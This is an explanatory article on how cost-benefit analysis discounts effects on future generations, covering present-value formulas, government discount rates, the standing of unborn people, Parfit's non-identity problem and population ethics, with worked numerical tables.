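# How cost-benefit analysis values benefits and costs for future generations

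## How does cost-benefit analysis compare effects that occur at different times?

Cost-benefit analysis adds up a policy's gains and losses in money terms to see whether the gains are larger. Governments use it to choose between public projects and to judge regulations, for example when deciding how high to build a sea wall or how tightly to limit a pollutant. The costs of such decisions tend to come early and the benefits late. A flood barrier takes a few years to build and may then protect a city for a century, while a cut in carbon emissions costs money now and reduces damage for hundreds of years. To compare amounts that arrive at different times, analysts convert each one into its present value, which is what a future benefit or cost is worth today. Economists call this conversion discounting. The social discount rate is the yearly rate, net of inflation, at which public analysts reduce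 the value of future benefits and costs. Over long periods, this rate often determines whether a project's benefits exceed its costs.

UK government departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) when they propose significant public spending. Analysts count a project's effects on the whole of UK society, from construction through to decommissioning, and subtract the discounted costs from the discounted benefits to get the net present social value. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency's handbook, EPA (2024), sets out the same method for environmental rules.

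### Willingness to pay and the compensation test

Analysts measure a gain by willingness to pay, which is the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm. If a household would pay up to £300 a year for a cleaner river, the analyst counts £300 a year as that household's gain, regardless of what it ends up paying in tax. For people who lose from a policy, analysts use the smallest payment they would accept for putting up with it, and EPA calls both measures "willingness to pay". Analysts can't ask people who are not yet born what they would pay or accept, so they usually assume that future people will want much the same things as people want now. EPA considers this assumption good enough in most cases.

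Adding these sums across people needs a justification, because a policy that is good on balance can still leave some people worse off. Under the strictest standard, from the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, a change is an improvement if at least one person gains and nobody loses. Almost no significant policy meets it. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks suggested a weaker rule, the potential compensation test (or Kaldor-Hicks test), under which a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. Suppose a flood barrier is worth £15 million to the people behind it and costs taxpayers elsewhere £10 million. The barrier passes because the people behind it could hand over £10 million and still be £5 million ahead. It passes even if they hand over nothing, and even if they are rich and the taxpayers are poor, since efficiency in this sense means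 the largest net benefit, "irrespective of to whom those net benefits accrue", as EPA puts it. Analysts can describe the distribution separately, and are expected to under the British rules, but it doesn't affect whether a policy passes the test.

### The present value formula

Discounting is compound interest run backwards. Timothy Brennan, an economist writing in the magazine Resources in 1995, illustrated it with $100 invested at 6% a year. The sum grows to $106 after one year, about $200 after twelve and almost $34,000 after a hundred, because each year's interest goes on to earn interest. In the other direction, $200 due in twelve years is worth about $100 today. In general, a benefit B that arrives t years from now has, at a yearly rate r, a present value of

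B / (1 + r)^t

To appraise a whole policy, the analyst subtracts each year's costs from its benefits, divides the difference by (1 + r)^t for that year, and adds up the results. The policy passes if this total, the net present value, is above zero. Both the amounts and the rate have to exclude inflation. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a supplement to the Green Book, warns analysts not to add the inflation rate to the discount rate, because doing so gives a wrong answer.

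Here is what £1 million is worth today if it arrives in 50, 100 or 200 years:

| Arrives in | At 1% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | £608,000 | £228,000 | £34,000 |
| 100 years | £370,000 | £52,000 | £1,150 |
| 200 years | £137,000 | £2,700 | £1.33 |

A project that costs £100,000 now and yields £1 million a century from now has a benefit worth about £370,000 today at a discount rate of 1%, but only £52,000 at 3%. The project passes at any rate below about 2.3% and fails at any rate above it, so two analysts who agree on every fact about the project can still disagree about whether to build it if they use different rates.

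Changing the discount rate can turn a net gain into a loss only when costs and benefits fall at different times. It cannot do so if they all fall in the same year or stay in the same proportion from year to year. The rate matters much more for many environmental policies, which have large costs at the start and benefits that arrive much later.

If a benefit recurs every year forever, its present value is the yearly amount divided by the discount rate, r. EPA gives the example of a wetland worth $20,000 a year, which has a present value of $1 million at 2%. At 7%, its present value would be about $286,000. A higher rate also reduces the share of the total that comes from later years. The years after the first hundred account for about 37% of the present value of an endless stream at 1%, but only about 0.1% at 7%. EPA advises analysts to stop the calculation once the remaining years become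 negligible after discounting, so a high rate also shortens the period they examine.

### Why a later sum counts for less

People in the future will probably be richer than we are, which is a reason to count their pounds for less than ours. An extra £100 does more for someone living on £10,000 a year than for someone living on £100,000. Consumption per person has grown since the Industrial Revolution, and if it went on growing at 1.3% a year, it would reach about thirteen times its present level in 200 years. The argument depends entirely on continued growth, so if our descendants were going to be poorer than we are, it would be a reason to count their pounds for more than ours.

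Capital earns a return, too. Brennan imagines an environmental programme that costs $100 today and brings $150 of benefits in twelve years. If other investments yield 6%, the same $100 would have grown to $200 by then, leaving people $50 better off than the programme would. Discounting leads to the same conclusion, because $150 in twelve years is worth about $75 today at 6%, less than the programme costs. The reasoning holds as long as someone makes the other investment and passes on the proceeds. If people spend the $100 on consumption this year instead, people twelve years from now get neither the $150 nor the $200.

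Another reason to discount future benefits is that a disaster might wipe them out before they arrive. In its February 2026 guidance, HM Treasury included one percentage point in its discount rate mainly for such catastrophes. EPA wants analysts to deal with doubts about a particular project's benefits separately, because raising the rate would hide those doubts from decision-makers. Uncertainty about how fast the economy will grow, however, is a reason to discount the distant future less.

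Finally, most people would rather have a good thing now than later, even if it would be exactly as good later. Economists call this pure time preference. It is unremarkable when people are planning their own lives, but it is a much odder reason to discount what happens to someone else. The Mercatus Center's *The Social Discount Rate*, a primer for policymakers, concedes that people's observed impatience does little to justify discounting effects on those not yet born. The primer bases the case for discounting across generations on the expectation that later people will be richer.

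These reasons support two rival methods of setting a discount rate. One method adds up separate amounts for some of the reasons. The British rate of 3.5%, which applied until October 2026, consisted of two percentage points for growing wealth, one for catastrophic risk and half a point for pure time preference. The other method uses the return on capital. In a perfect capital market with no taxes or uncertainty, both methods would give the same rate, because people would save until the return on one more pound just made up for the wait. Real markets have taxes and risk, so the rates differ.

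### Discounting consumption and discounting well-being

Analysts can apply the present value formula to consumption or to well-being. Economists measure consumption in money and define it broadly enough to include clean air and other goods without a price. Analysts discount consumption on the grounds that a pound will do less good later, or that it could have been invested and grown in the meantime. Discounting well-being means giving a person's well-being less weight because of when it occurs.

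It is possible to do the former without the latter, as a short derivation makes clear. Arrow, Cropper and colleagues (2012), in *How Should Benefits and Costs Be Discounted in an Intergenerational Context?*, imagine a planner who wants the greatest total of well-being over time, and ask what amount today, ε, would be exactly as good as one more pound at time t. The planner is indifferent when the gain in well-being is the same on both sides:

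u′(c₀) × ε = e^(−δt) × u′(c_t)

Here u′(c) is the extra well-being that one more pound brings to someone who already consumes c, c₀ is consumption today, and c_t is consumption at time t. Pure time preference, δ, is the rate at which the weight given to well-being itself falls the further in the future it occurs.

If δ is zero, everyone's well-being counts equally whenever they live. The value of ε is still below a pound if people at time t are richer, because u′(c_t) is then smaller than u′(c₀). If doubling someone's consumption halves the good that an extra pound does, a person in 200 years who is thirteen times richer than we are gets a thirteenth as much good from it, so a pound then is worth less than 8p today. If δ is 1% instead, it is worth about 1p. The Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, combines both effects into a single yearly rate.

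Much confusion about discounting comes from treating the discount rate on money as if it were δ, the rate at which wellbeing itself is discounted. At a 3% discount rate on money, a pound due in a century counts for about a nineteenth of a pound today. A government can use this rate without holding that people living a century from now matter a nineteenth as much as we do, since most or all of the 3% may reflect the expectation that they will be richer. Someone who thinks that all generations matter equally will reject any positive δ, but that view alone is no reason to reject a positive discount rate on money.

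### When the horizon exceeds a generation

EPA distinguishes between effects within the lifetimes of people now alive and effects that come later. Within those lifetimes, the same person can pay for a policy and later benefit from it, so the discount rate can describe how people weigh their own present against their own future, as they do when they save for old age. Over longer periods, the people who pay and the people who benefit are different. Climate policy, radioactive waste and the loss of species all involve these longer periods. In most such cases, the present generation pays for protection that mainly benefits people not yet born.

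This makes the potential compensation test harder to rely on. Suppose that people today gain from a waste store that will do £1 million of damage in a hundred years. At 3%, a fund of £52,000 opened now would grow enough to pay for the damage in full, so the present value is the amount that the winners would have to put aside. But the test doesn't require anyone to open the fund, and if someone did, several generations of governments would have to leave it alone. When people today pay and future generations gain, the beneficiaries cannot send money back, and people today could recoup the cost only by bequeathing less capital or more public debt. EPA reports that some economists treat the federal government's borrowing rate as the price at which wealth can move between generations, while others conclude that the practical obstacles limit what the test can establish. These obstacles look serious,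 because over a century or more there may be no institution able to carry out a transfer at that rate.

Almost no market runs that long either. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), written for the British Treasury, lists the Bank of England's inflation-adjusted yields on government bonds for periods of 10 to 40 years, which were between 1.7% and 2.2% in June 2026. There is no such yield for a benefit due in 2150. Arrow and colleagues observe that even the yield on a 30-year bond probably reflects how people make trade-offs within their own generation.

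Small differences in the discount rate compound over time. £1 million due in ten years is worth £820,000 today at a rate of 2% and £744,000 at 3%. If it is due in a hundred years, the figures are £138,000 and £52,000, and at two hundred years the lower rate gives a value seven times as large. An error of one percentage point that would be tolerable in the appraisal of a road can therefore outweigh everything else in the appraisal of a climate policy. Freeman and Groom want appraisals of projects that affect later generations to report undiscounted yearly benefits and costs as well, partly for reasons of fairness.

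### The 2011 panel

By 2010, US practice could give different weights to two benefits arriving in the same year. In its analysis of new fuel economy standards for cars, EPA discounted the benefits of lower carbon emissions at 2.5%, 3% and 5%, but discounted fuel savings at 3% and 7%. In September 2011, at a workshop at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, the agency asked twelve economists whether the Ramsey rule should set the rate over long horizons, whether the rate should decline for more distant effects, and how to treat near and distant effects consistently. Arrow and colleagues published the panel's report in December 2012. The panel agreed that the rule is a useful framework, that theory gives compelling arguments for a declining rate, and that all effects in a given year must be discounted at the same rate. It did not agree on which numbers to put into the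 rule. Some members would take them from ethical principles or public policy choices, others from behaviour in financial markets. In July 2013 the economists made the case for a declining rate to a wider readership in the journal *Science*. US federal guidance first set out a declining schedule in 2023, as Freeman and Groom recount, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered its revocation, which restored the 3% and 7% rates of 2003.

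## Do people not yet born have standing in the analysis?

Analysts have to decide whose gains and losses to include before adding them up. A person has standing if the analyst counts their gains and losses. The term comes from law, where someone needs standing to bring a case. The textbook chapter *Standing and Perspective in CBA* credits Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae with bringing the concept into cost-benefit analysis.

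Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, complained that analysts had paid too little attention to whose benefits they count. Their difficult cases included foreigners, criminals, foetuses and future generations. They wrote that a person can get standing by taking part in the decision, by having their preferences counted, by having their welfare counted if they cannot express preferences, or by having a representative they did not choose. People who will be born in 2150 cannot take part or say what they want. At most, an analyst can estimate their welfare, or a representative such as an official guardian for future generations can act for them.

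Zerbe (1991), in *Comment*, replied that a question about standing is a question about rights. A thief may value stolen goods more than their owner does, but Zerbe (2023), in *A Foundation for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, says analysts should ignore the thief's gain because theft is illegal. The law is much less clear about what people alive today owe to those born in 2150.

Most analysts think future generations should count, and probably count equally, according to David Weisbach and Cass Sunstein's 2007 introduction to a University of Chicago symposium on the subject (quoted in Crespi 2011). There is less agreement about how to count them. Suppose a policy saves £10 million now and causes £1 billion of harm in 150 years, when everyone now alive will be dead. The policy passes a cost-benefit test if only people now alive have standing. If future people have standing too, the result depends on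 the discount rate.

### Counting only people alive today

On the narrowest view, only people alive today have standing, and the future matters to the extent that they would pay to improve it. The argument is that willingness to pay measures what a policy is worth to people who exist and have preferences, and many of those people care about what happens after their deaths. Cowen (2007) reports that economists often say altruism largely solves the problem of excluding future generations, because people care about their children, grandchildren and great-grandchildren. This concern may reach further because generations overlap. A grandmother who cares about her grandson has some reason to care about the people he will care about.

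Long, Zerbe and Davis, in *The Social Discount Rate as a Function of Individuals' Time Preferences*, work out what the analyst would have to calculate. The expected value today, to one living person, of a policy's effects in year t is

p × Z + (1 − p) × V × e^(−rt)

Here p is the chance that the person will be dead by year t. V is what they would pay in that year if they were still alive, and r is their personal discount rate. Z is what they would pay today for the policy to have those effects in year t, after their death. The analyst adjusts the result for the person's dislike of risk, then adds up the amounts for all living people and all years.

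In the example, p is 1 for everybody, so V drops out and the £1 billion of harm affects the result only through Z. The calculation needs no discount rate because people state Z in today's money. If nobody alive cares about the harm, Z is zero and the policy passes with a gain of £10 million. But in a country of 70 million people, £10 million is about 14p each, so the policy fails if people would pay 20p on average to prevent the harm.

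Z is hard to measure. Long and colleagues expect that an analyst using their method in practice would probably set it to zero, which would exclude every effect that comes after the deaths of people now alive. Surveys offer some evidence that people care about the future, though this is hard to separate from self-interest. In *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis*, Viscusi (2007) reports how much more Europeans would pay for petrol that did less harm to the environment. Respondents aged 15 to 34 would pay 2.8% more on average, and those aged 65 and over would pay 1.0% more. Viscusi attributes the decline with age to self-interest, since older people will see less of the benefit. But the oldest group would still pay something, and some of that may be for the sake of others.

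People's market behavior probably understates their concern for future generations. Hubacek and Mauerhofer (2008), in *Future Generations*, describe the "isolation paradox", in which a person will give up consumption for future generations only if others are certain to do the same. Someone who saves alone makes almost no difference to the world of 2150. Kopp and Portney, in *Mock Referenda for Intergenerational Decisionmaking*, would use a mock referendum instead of discounting damages that are centuries away. This could help with the paradox, because a tax approved by referendum binds everyone.

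Even a perfect survey would not answer a more basic objection. Hubacek and Mauerhofer quote the economist Herman Daly, who complains that this kind of present value measures how much we care about future people and doesn't measure their actual welfare. If people today became more callous, the same £1 billion of harm would count for less, even though its victims would be no better off. The rule also excludes a child who will be born next year and may live into the next century.

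### Counting future people in full

The alternative is to count everyone a policy affects, whenever they live. A flood does the same damage to a family living in 2150 as to one living now, and analysts who aim to add up all gains and losses need a reason to leave any out. According to Long and colleagues, standard practice already does not distinguish between current and future citizens.

Viscusi also gives future people's benefits and costs the same standing as ours, and discounts theirs and ours at the same rate. He considers this generous, and suspects that it goes well beyond what people today would choose to pay. He asks why analysts shouldn't value effects on future generations at zero, since future people cannot pay us to make sacrifices for them and we do not know what they will want.

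Analysts estimate what unborn people will value by assuming that they will want much the same things as we do, then adjusting what people would pay now for expected growth in incomes and changes in the environment. The assumption seems safe for illness or flooding, which people in 2150 will almost certainly want to avoid. It is less safe for landscapes and species. People who grow up without coral reefs might not miss them, or might pay a great deal for the few that remain. Kysar (2007), in *Discounting . . . on Stilts*, points out that it is odd to assume people's wants will stay the same when climate change will make the future very different from the present.

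Kysar has another objection to imputed values. Economists like the Pareto standard because each person judges whether a change makes them better off, and nobody has to compare one person's welfare with another's. When the people affected do not yet exist, the analyst makes that judgement for them. A large policy may also change which people are born, so it is unclear whether the people it harms would otherwise have been better off.

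Discounting becomes more complicated too. Kysar argues that if the reason for discounting is that people are impatient, it should apply only during their own lives, since nobody is impatient before being born. Long and colleagues deal with this by discounting a future citizen's gains and losses to the year of birth at that person's own rate, and from there to today at a rate based on the return on capital. (By "birth" they mean roughly the age of 18, when a person can sign contracts.) A future citizen who gains from a policy is like someone borrowing from present people, and the return on capital is the interest present people could have earned on the loan. When a future citizen loses, the roles are reversed.

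Present and later generations are unlikely to repay each other. Viscusi observes that governments can shift costs to later taxpayers by running deficits, but the debt isn't tied to policies those taxpayers would have chosen. Dexter Samida and David Weisbach, whom Kysar criticises, suggest that later generations could undo one kind of legacy about as easily as another. Kysar disagrees, citing Chicago's lakeshore. Planners declared it public ground, to remain free of buildings forever, and he thinks this made people more reluctant to sell it. His example suggests that a protected place may last longer as a legacy than money.

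Even a compensation fund that survived for 150 years might pay the wrong people. If the harm includes deaths, the money goes to a generation as a group, and the people who died get none of it.

### Whether altruism counts twice

If an analysis already counts future people in full, adding what present people would pay on their behalf can count the same benefit twice. Suppose that a sea wall would bring people in the next century benefits worth £100 million today but leave them with repair bills worth £120 million, making them £20 million worse off. If people alive today would pay £50 million for their descendants to have the protection, and the analyst adds this sum, the wall appears to produce a net gain of £30 million, even though it harms the only people it affects.

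It is a mistake to count altruists' pleasure at the benefits without their distress at the costs. Pure altruists, as economists call people who care about their descendants' overall well-being and respect their preferences, would oppose the wall once they knew about the repair bills. Paternalistic altruists care about something more specific, such as whether later people have rivers full of wild salmon, even if those people would not have chosen to pay for them. This preference is the altruists' own, so counting it doesn't duplicate anything.

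*Economic theory and psychology of non-use values* (Land Economics, 1997) concludes that analysts should include bequest values that come from paternalistic altruism, or from a belief that the present generation is overusing a resource. Other bequest values may double-count benefits, depending partly on whether people believe they can pass on wealth in other ways. A grandfather who can leave his heirs money has no reason to pay more for a sea wall than it is worth to them. If he thinks the money will never reach them, the wall may be his only way to help them.

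Zerbe goes further and would count all moral sentiments as goods that people are willing to pay for. He argues that the double-counting objection fails once analysts include the administrative cost of compensating people. This argument is stronger over 150 years than over ten, because compensation is much harder to deliver over the longer period, but it still doesn't justify the sea wall. At the least, a survey about such a project should tell people about the costs their descendants would bear as well as the benefits.

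### Leaving distant generations to the legislature

In *Agencies Should Ignore Distant-Future Generations* (2007), Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, proposed that agencies leave people in the distant future out of their analyses and that legislatures decide what to do for them. The proposal's appeal is accountability, because how much people today should sacrifice for people in 2150 is a moral and political question, and voters do not elect the officials who write regulatory analyses. An official who changes the discount rate from 3% to 2% can multiply the weight of distant harms several times without a vote. A legislature can debate the question openly, and it can also raise taxes, pay down debt or protect land permanently, which most agencies cannot do.

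The proposal works only if legislatures decide how to weigh future generations. US environmental statutes mostly don't specify this, according to *Whose Interests Count?*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet. The post gives one exception, the National Environmental Policy Act, which describes each generation as "trustee of the environment for succeeding generations". The Supreme Court has held that this provision is not legally enforceable, but the post still takes it as a sign that Congress wants regulators to consider the future. If so, an agency that followed Posner would depart from the little guidance it has.

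Where the law gives no instruction, leaving people in the distant future out of the analysis has the same effect as valuing harm to them at zero. Agencies would also need a date after which they stopped counting harm. At a 3% discount rate, £1 billion of harm in a hundred years is worth £52 million today, but with a cut-off at a hundred years, the same harm one year later would be valued at zero. Legislators answer to living voters, so they may do no more for the future than those voters' altruism demands. In *Valuing Future Lives*, Hemel and Masur (2026) argue that agencies should instead presume that lives saved in the future have the same value as lives saved today.

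### One policy under different rules

Here is how the policy that saves £10 million now and causes £1 billion of harm in 150 years fares under each rule:

| Who counts | Value of the harm today | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today, and none of them cares | £0 | Passes by £10 million |
| Only people alive today, and 70 million of them would pay 20p each | £14 million | Fails by £4 million |
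| Everyone, discounted at 2% | £51 million | Fails by £41 million |
| Everyone, discounted at 3% | £11.9 million | Fails by £1.9 million |
| Everyone, discounted at 3.5% | £5.7 million | Passes by £4.3 million |
| Everyone, discounted at 7% | £39,000 | Passes by almost £10 million |
| Agencies leave out distant generations | Not counted | Passes by £10 million unless a law forbids it |

With full standing for future people, the policy fails at any discount rate below about 3.1% and passes at any rate above it. Changing the rate by half a percentage point can reverse the decision, so standing does little to protect people in the distant future until someone settles the rate. At 7%, £1 billion of harm to them counts for less than many people earn in a year, even though they have full standing. Their interests would count for more if they had no standing but each person alive today were willing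 to pay 20p to protect them.

### Kysar's charge

Kysar considers this a fault in the method itself. He argues that analysts who discount effects on future generations have already settled the question of fairness between generations, because in using a discount rate they take the present distribution of rights and resources for granted. Present people are treated as owning the resources, so a future harm outweighs a present saving only if it exceeds what the saving could have grown to by then. In the example, at 3.5%, the harm would have to exceed £1.74 billion to outweigh a saving of £10 million today. If future people had a right to be free of the harm, analysts would first have to ask whether present people may impose it at all.

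Kysar also thinks that using market interest rates to decide how much to conserve is circular, because those rates depend partly on how much oil, soil, fresh water and other natural wealth people save for later. If a society decided to leave more to its descendants, its interest rate would change, and so would the results of its cost-benefit analyses. The philosopher John Broome had argued that taking interest rates as given is a fair approximation, and the legal scholar Louis Kaplow that most projects are too small to affect them much. Kysar accepts that the circularity may not matter much for modest decisions, but he does not accept this for climate or energy policy. He adds that small decisions can accumulate, as they did when one local fishery after another collapsed. A £10 million policy will not change a country's interest rate, so his circularity argument has little force in the example,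 but the argument about rights applies to a policy of any size.

Sunstein and Rowell (2007), in *On discounting regulatory benefits*, agree that discounting can produce serious unfairness between generations, but think this requires a separate analysis. They add that refusing to discount will often hurt future generations. Kysar doubts that the two analyses will stay separate in practice, because once analysts have published a figure for the largest net benefit, any concession to fairness looks like a loss of welfare. His worry is reasonable. If a policy gives people today £10 million and causes £1 billion of harm to people 150 years from now, its net present value at a 3.5% discount rate is a gain of £4.3 million. A minister who sees only that figure will not see who gains and who is harmed.

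## How can an analysis count people whose existence depends on the policy?

If the policy that saves £10 million now and causes £1 billion of harm in 150 years is large enough, the people alive in 150 years will not be the people who would have lived without it, so it is not a simple case of one group gaining at another's expense. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, part of his book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) points out that each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if your parents had conceived a month earlier or later, they would have had a different child. A large policy affects where people work and whom they meet, so different couples form and children are conceived at different times. The change spreads as those children have children of their own. Parfit thinks that after one or two centuries, nobody living in the community would have been born if the other policy had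 been chosen. He asks how many of us could claim that we would exist even if railways and cars had never been invented.

Parfit's main example is a community choosing whether to deplete or conserve certain resources. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many centuries, because people have to find substitutes for what has gone. These later people still have lives worth living, and they would never have existed under Conservation, so Depletion is not worse for them. Since it isn't worse for the people who enjoyed the resources either, it is worse for nobody who ever lives. Parfit is sure that there is still a moral reason against Depletion, and he calls the difficulty of explaining that reason the non-identity problem.

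Some acts harm future people without affecting who is born. In Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands. Parfit assumes that the same people would have been born if the technician had checked the tank. They would have escaped the leak, so the technician harms them in the ordinary way. A carbon tax or a national energy policy, by contrast, changes how millions of people live, and so affects who is born.

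### Crespi's fatal flaw

If someone would not exist without a policy, an analyst cannot work out how much better or worse off the policy makes them, because there is nothing to compare. Compensation also loses its usual meaning, since there is no position without the policy to which a fund could restore them. The Pareto standard fails for the same reason. Broome points out in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations* that one outcome cannot be at least as good as another for everyone if some people exist in only one of them.

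Economists have tried to adapt the idea of efficiency to such cases. Kuruc, Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Population Issues in Welfare Economics, Ethics, and Policy Evaluation*, describe a version that compares only the people who exist in both outcomes, and show that it can go round in a circle:

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | never born |
| Y | 9 | never born | 9 |
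| Z | never born | 11 | 0 |

X ranks above Y because person 1 is better off, Y ranks above Z because person 3 is, and Z ranks above X because person 2 is. Another version assigns a level of well-being to non-existence, so people gain by being born if their well-being is above that level. Nearly every outcome then counts as efficient, because any change would deprive somebody of existence.

Crespi argues in *The Fatal Flaw of Cost-Benefit Analysis* that the problem may make cost-benefit analysis unusable. Analysts value a future harm by imagining the same people living without the policy, but those people would not exist without it. If analysts compared the policy with never existing, future people would be willing to pay a great deal for it, however bad its effects. Crespi imagines a government dumping its most radioactive waste in the Pacific in steel barrels that will leak centuries later.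 Dumping saves billions of dollars a year, and the people living with the leaks would rather be alive than never have existed, so the analysis shows an enormous benefit. It would also show an enormous benefit for storing the waste safely, and for any other policy.

He doesn't think discounting can solve this. Even a rate of 15% reduces a benefit 30 years away by a factor of only about 66, and he suggests that only a rate of several hundred per cent would make the benefits of existence negligible. Analysts could leave future people out, but they would then favour almost anything that helped people today.

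Choosing between policies requires only the difference between their outcomes, so it doesn't need the usual baseline, which Crespi rightly says is impossible. Suppose that a billion people will be alive in 2300 whether the government dumps the waste or stores it, though not the same billion. Life is worth 100 units of well-being to each of them, and leaking barrels would take away 5. Total well-being is then 95 billion units under dumping and 100 billion under storage. The value of existence cancels out, and storage is better by 5 billion units, just as it would be in a conventional analysis. Eric Posner suggested to Crespi in a letter that the two groups would cancel out. Crespi objects that the benefits do not offset one another, because almost everybody born under a policy gains from it. They do gain, but people gain from existing under either policy, so those gains cancel when the policies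 are compared, whether life is worth 100 units or 1,000, provided that the two groups are the same size.

### Comparing whoever lives at each date

The calculation compares the lives of whoever is alive in 2300, regardless of whether any particular person gains or loses. Parfit proposes a principle of this kind, Q, under which, if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people are worse off is worse.

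Parfit tests the idea with two medical programmes, only one of which the government can afford. One treats pregnant women for a condition that would otherwise give their children a disability. The other finds women with a temporary condition that has the same effect, and advises them to wait two months before conceiving. With either programme, 1,000 more children a year are born without the disability. The first cures children who would have existed anyway, while the second leads to different children being born. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile, though he knows people who disagree. If he is right, an analyst can estimate the effects of a flood on "the residents of 2150" without knowing who they will be.

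Comparing people in the two populations one by one is harder. Broome imagines that cutting greenhouse gas emissions happens to lead to the birth of some people who are grumpy by nature. They might be less happy than anyone in the more polluted world, so no way of pairing up the two populations would make everyone in the cleaner world at least as well off as their counterpart. He suggests comparing the resources people inherit, because well-being depends too much on who they are. Cost-benefit analysis mostly does this already when it values a flood by the homes and income it destroys. It still has to weigh one resource against another, for example if the next generation inherits cleaner air but fewer roads.

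### Rights and minimum standards

Another reply is that all future people will have rights, such as a right not to be poisoned or a right to a decent standard of living, whoever they turn out to be. Anyone who falls below this minimum has a complaint, regardless of how they would have fared otherwise. Analysts could reject every option that leaves people below the minimum and compare the rest by net benefit. This constraint would probably rule out Crespi's barrels.

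But these rights could never have been fulfilled, because the people who hold them would not exist if we had chosen the policy that respected them. Broome finds it hard to believe in such a right. Parfit adds that people might waive it. He recalls a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother was 14 when he was born, and his early years were hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit accepts that not everyone would feel this way, so rights may still carry some weight.

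Minimum standards give no reason to reject Depletion in a milder version of Parfit's example, in which people are much better off after Depletion than we are now, though less well off than people would have been under Conservation. No plausible minimum standard is breached. Many real decisions are like this, since governments often expect people in 2150 to be richer than we are under every option. Governments can use a minimum standard to rule out disasters, but not to decide how much to spend on making a prosperous future better.

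### Accepting that nobody is wronged

One could also accept that choices like Depletion wrong nobody. In *What's Wrong With Dumping Radioactive Wastes in the Ocean?*, Crespi concludes that, on conventional ethical premises, we have no obligations to future generations. Parfit uses the same reasoning to reject one of those premises, that whatever is bad must be bad for someone. He relies on most people agreeing that centuries of worse lives are a reason against Depletion, and someone who disagrees can keep the premise.

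Broome distinguishes duties of justice from the duty to do good. Duties of justice are owed to particular people, and he doubts that we owe any to people whose existence depends on what we do. But he thinks governments also have a duty to do good, which includes making future people better off than whoever might have lived in their place. This seems the most natural position for cost-benefit analysis, which does not establish who has wronged whom. Adopting it means giving up the idea that a future loss is a debt that someone could in principle repay.

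### When the number of people changes

Parfit's principle Q applies only if the number of people stays the same, and many policies change that number. The main ways of comparing populations of different sizes use people's lifetime well-being, w. Here, w is zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

- On the total view, the value of a world is the sum of everyone's well-being, w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ.
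- On the average view, it is that sum divided by the number of people, n.
- On a critical-level view, it is the sum of (w − u), where u is the level above which an extra life makes the world better.

Imagine two worlds, one in which 8 billion people ever live, each with a well-being of 10, and another in which 12 billion ever live, each with a well-being of 8:

| | Smaller world | Larger world | Better world |
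|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 80 billion | 96 billion | Larger |
| Average | 10 | 8 | Smaller |
| Critical level of 3 | 56 billion | 60 billion | Larger |
| Critical level of 5 | 40 billion | 36 billion | Smaller |

Under the critical-level view, the larger world is better if u is below 4, and the smaller one is better if u is above 4. The total view is the special case in which u is zero.

Each view has consequences that are hard to accept. On the total view, a world of 1,000 billion people with a well-being of 0.1 is better than either of these two worlds, because its total is 100 billion. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. On the average view, the value of a new life depends on people long dead. If 100 billion people with a well-being of 2 had lived earlier in both worlds, the larger world would have the higher average, 2.64 against 2.59, even though the later people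 were the same as before.

A high critical level leads to the "sadistic conclusion," an objection Bykvist (2007) raises against Broome. If the critical level u is 5, a billion people whose lives are worse than nothing, at −1, score −6 billion, while 12 billion people with decent lives, at 4, score −12 billion, so the miserable population counts as better. A lower critical level weakens this objection but brings back the Repugnant Conclusion. Broome answers that the right level is vague. He also cites proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that various sets of attractive principles about population contradict one another, so every theory must reject at least one attractive principle.

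### What standard practice leaves out

Most cost-benefit analyses avoid these questions by taking the population as given, as the Ramsey rule does. Suppose a planner counts the well-being of all N people alive at time t as N × u(c), where c is consumption per person. An extra pound shared among them gives each person 1/N of a pound, so it adds N × u′(c) × 1/N = u′(c). N cancels, and the discount rate depends on growth in consumption per person.

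The Ramsey rule is enough only if the policy doesn't change the number of people. If the policy adds a person, the planner also has to know how far that person's well-being is above or below the critical level, at which an extra life counts as neither a gain nor a loss. The rule doesn't include this, because it uses only the extra well-being that more consumption brings. Adding the same amount to everyone's well-being would leave the discount rate unchanged but could turn an extra life from a loss into a gain.

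In practice, analysts give no value to the lives of people who would exist only because of the policy. *Should We Value Population?* (Broome, 2005) uses road safety as an example. Many of the people saved by safer roads will have children, and their descendants may eventually far outnumber them, but economists count only the lives saved. Britain's health advisory body, NICE, likewise gave no value to the lives of children born through fertility treatment when it assessed that treatment in 2013.

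Cost-benefit analysis also gives no value to the births that a catastrophe prevents. Kuruc and colleagues quote the economist Angus Deaton's figures for the Chinese famine of 1958–61, which killed about 35 million people and prevented perhaps 40 million births. A standard analysis would count the deaths but not the missing births. With extinction, the omission could be much larger. Suppose a programme removes a one-in-100,000 chance of a disaster that would kill 8 billion people and prevent 80 billion later births. On average, the programme saves 80,000 existing people and makes possible 800,000 later births, which the analysis leaves out. If the disaster made everyone infertile without killing anybody, the analysis would count little beyond what living people would pay to prevent it. The allowance for catastrophes in the Treasury's discount rate doesn't correct this omission, because it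 puts no value on preventing a catastrophe.

### Is it safe to ignore extra lives?

Broome thinks analysts ignore population because they share the intuition that creating a person with an ordinary life is neither good nor bad in itself. He argues that this intuition is mistaken. If adding someone with a well-being of 8 were exactly as good as not adding them, and the same were true of someone with a well-being of 5, the two additions would be equally good. But adding the person with a well-being of 8 is plainly better, so at most one level of well-being can be neutral in this sense.

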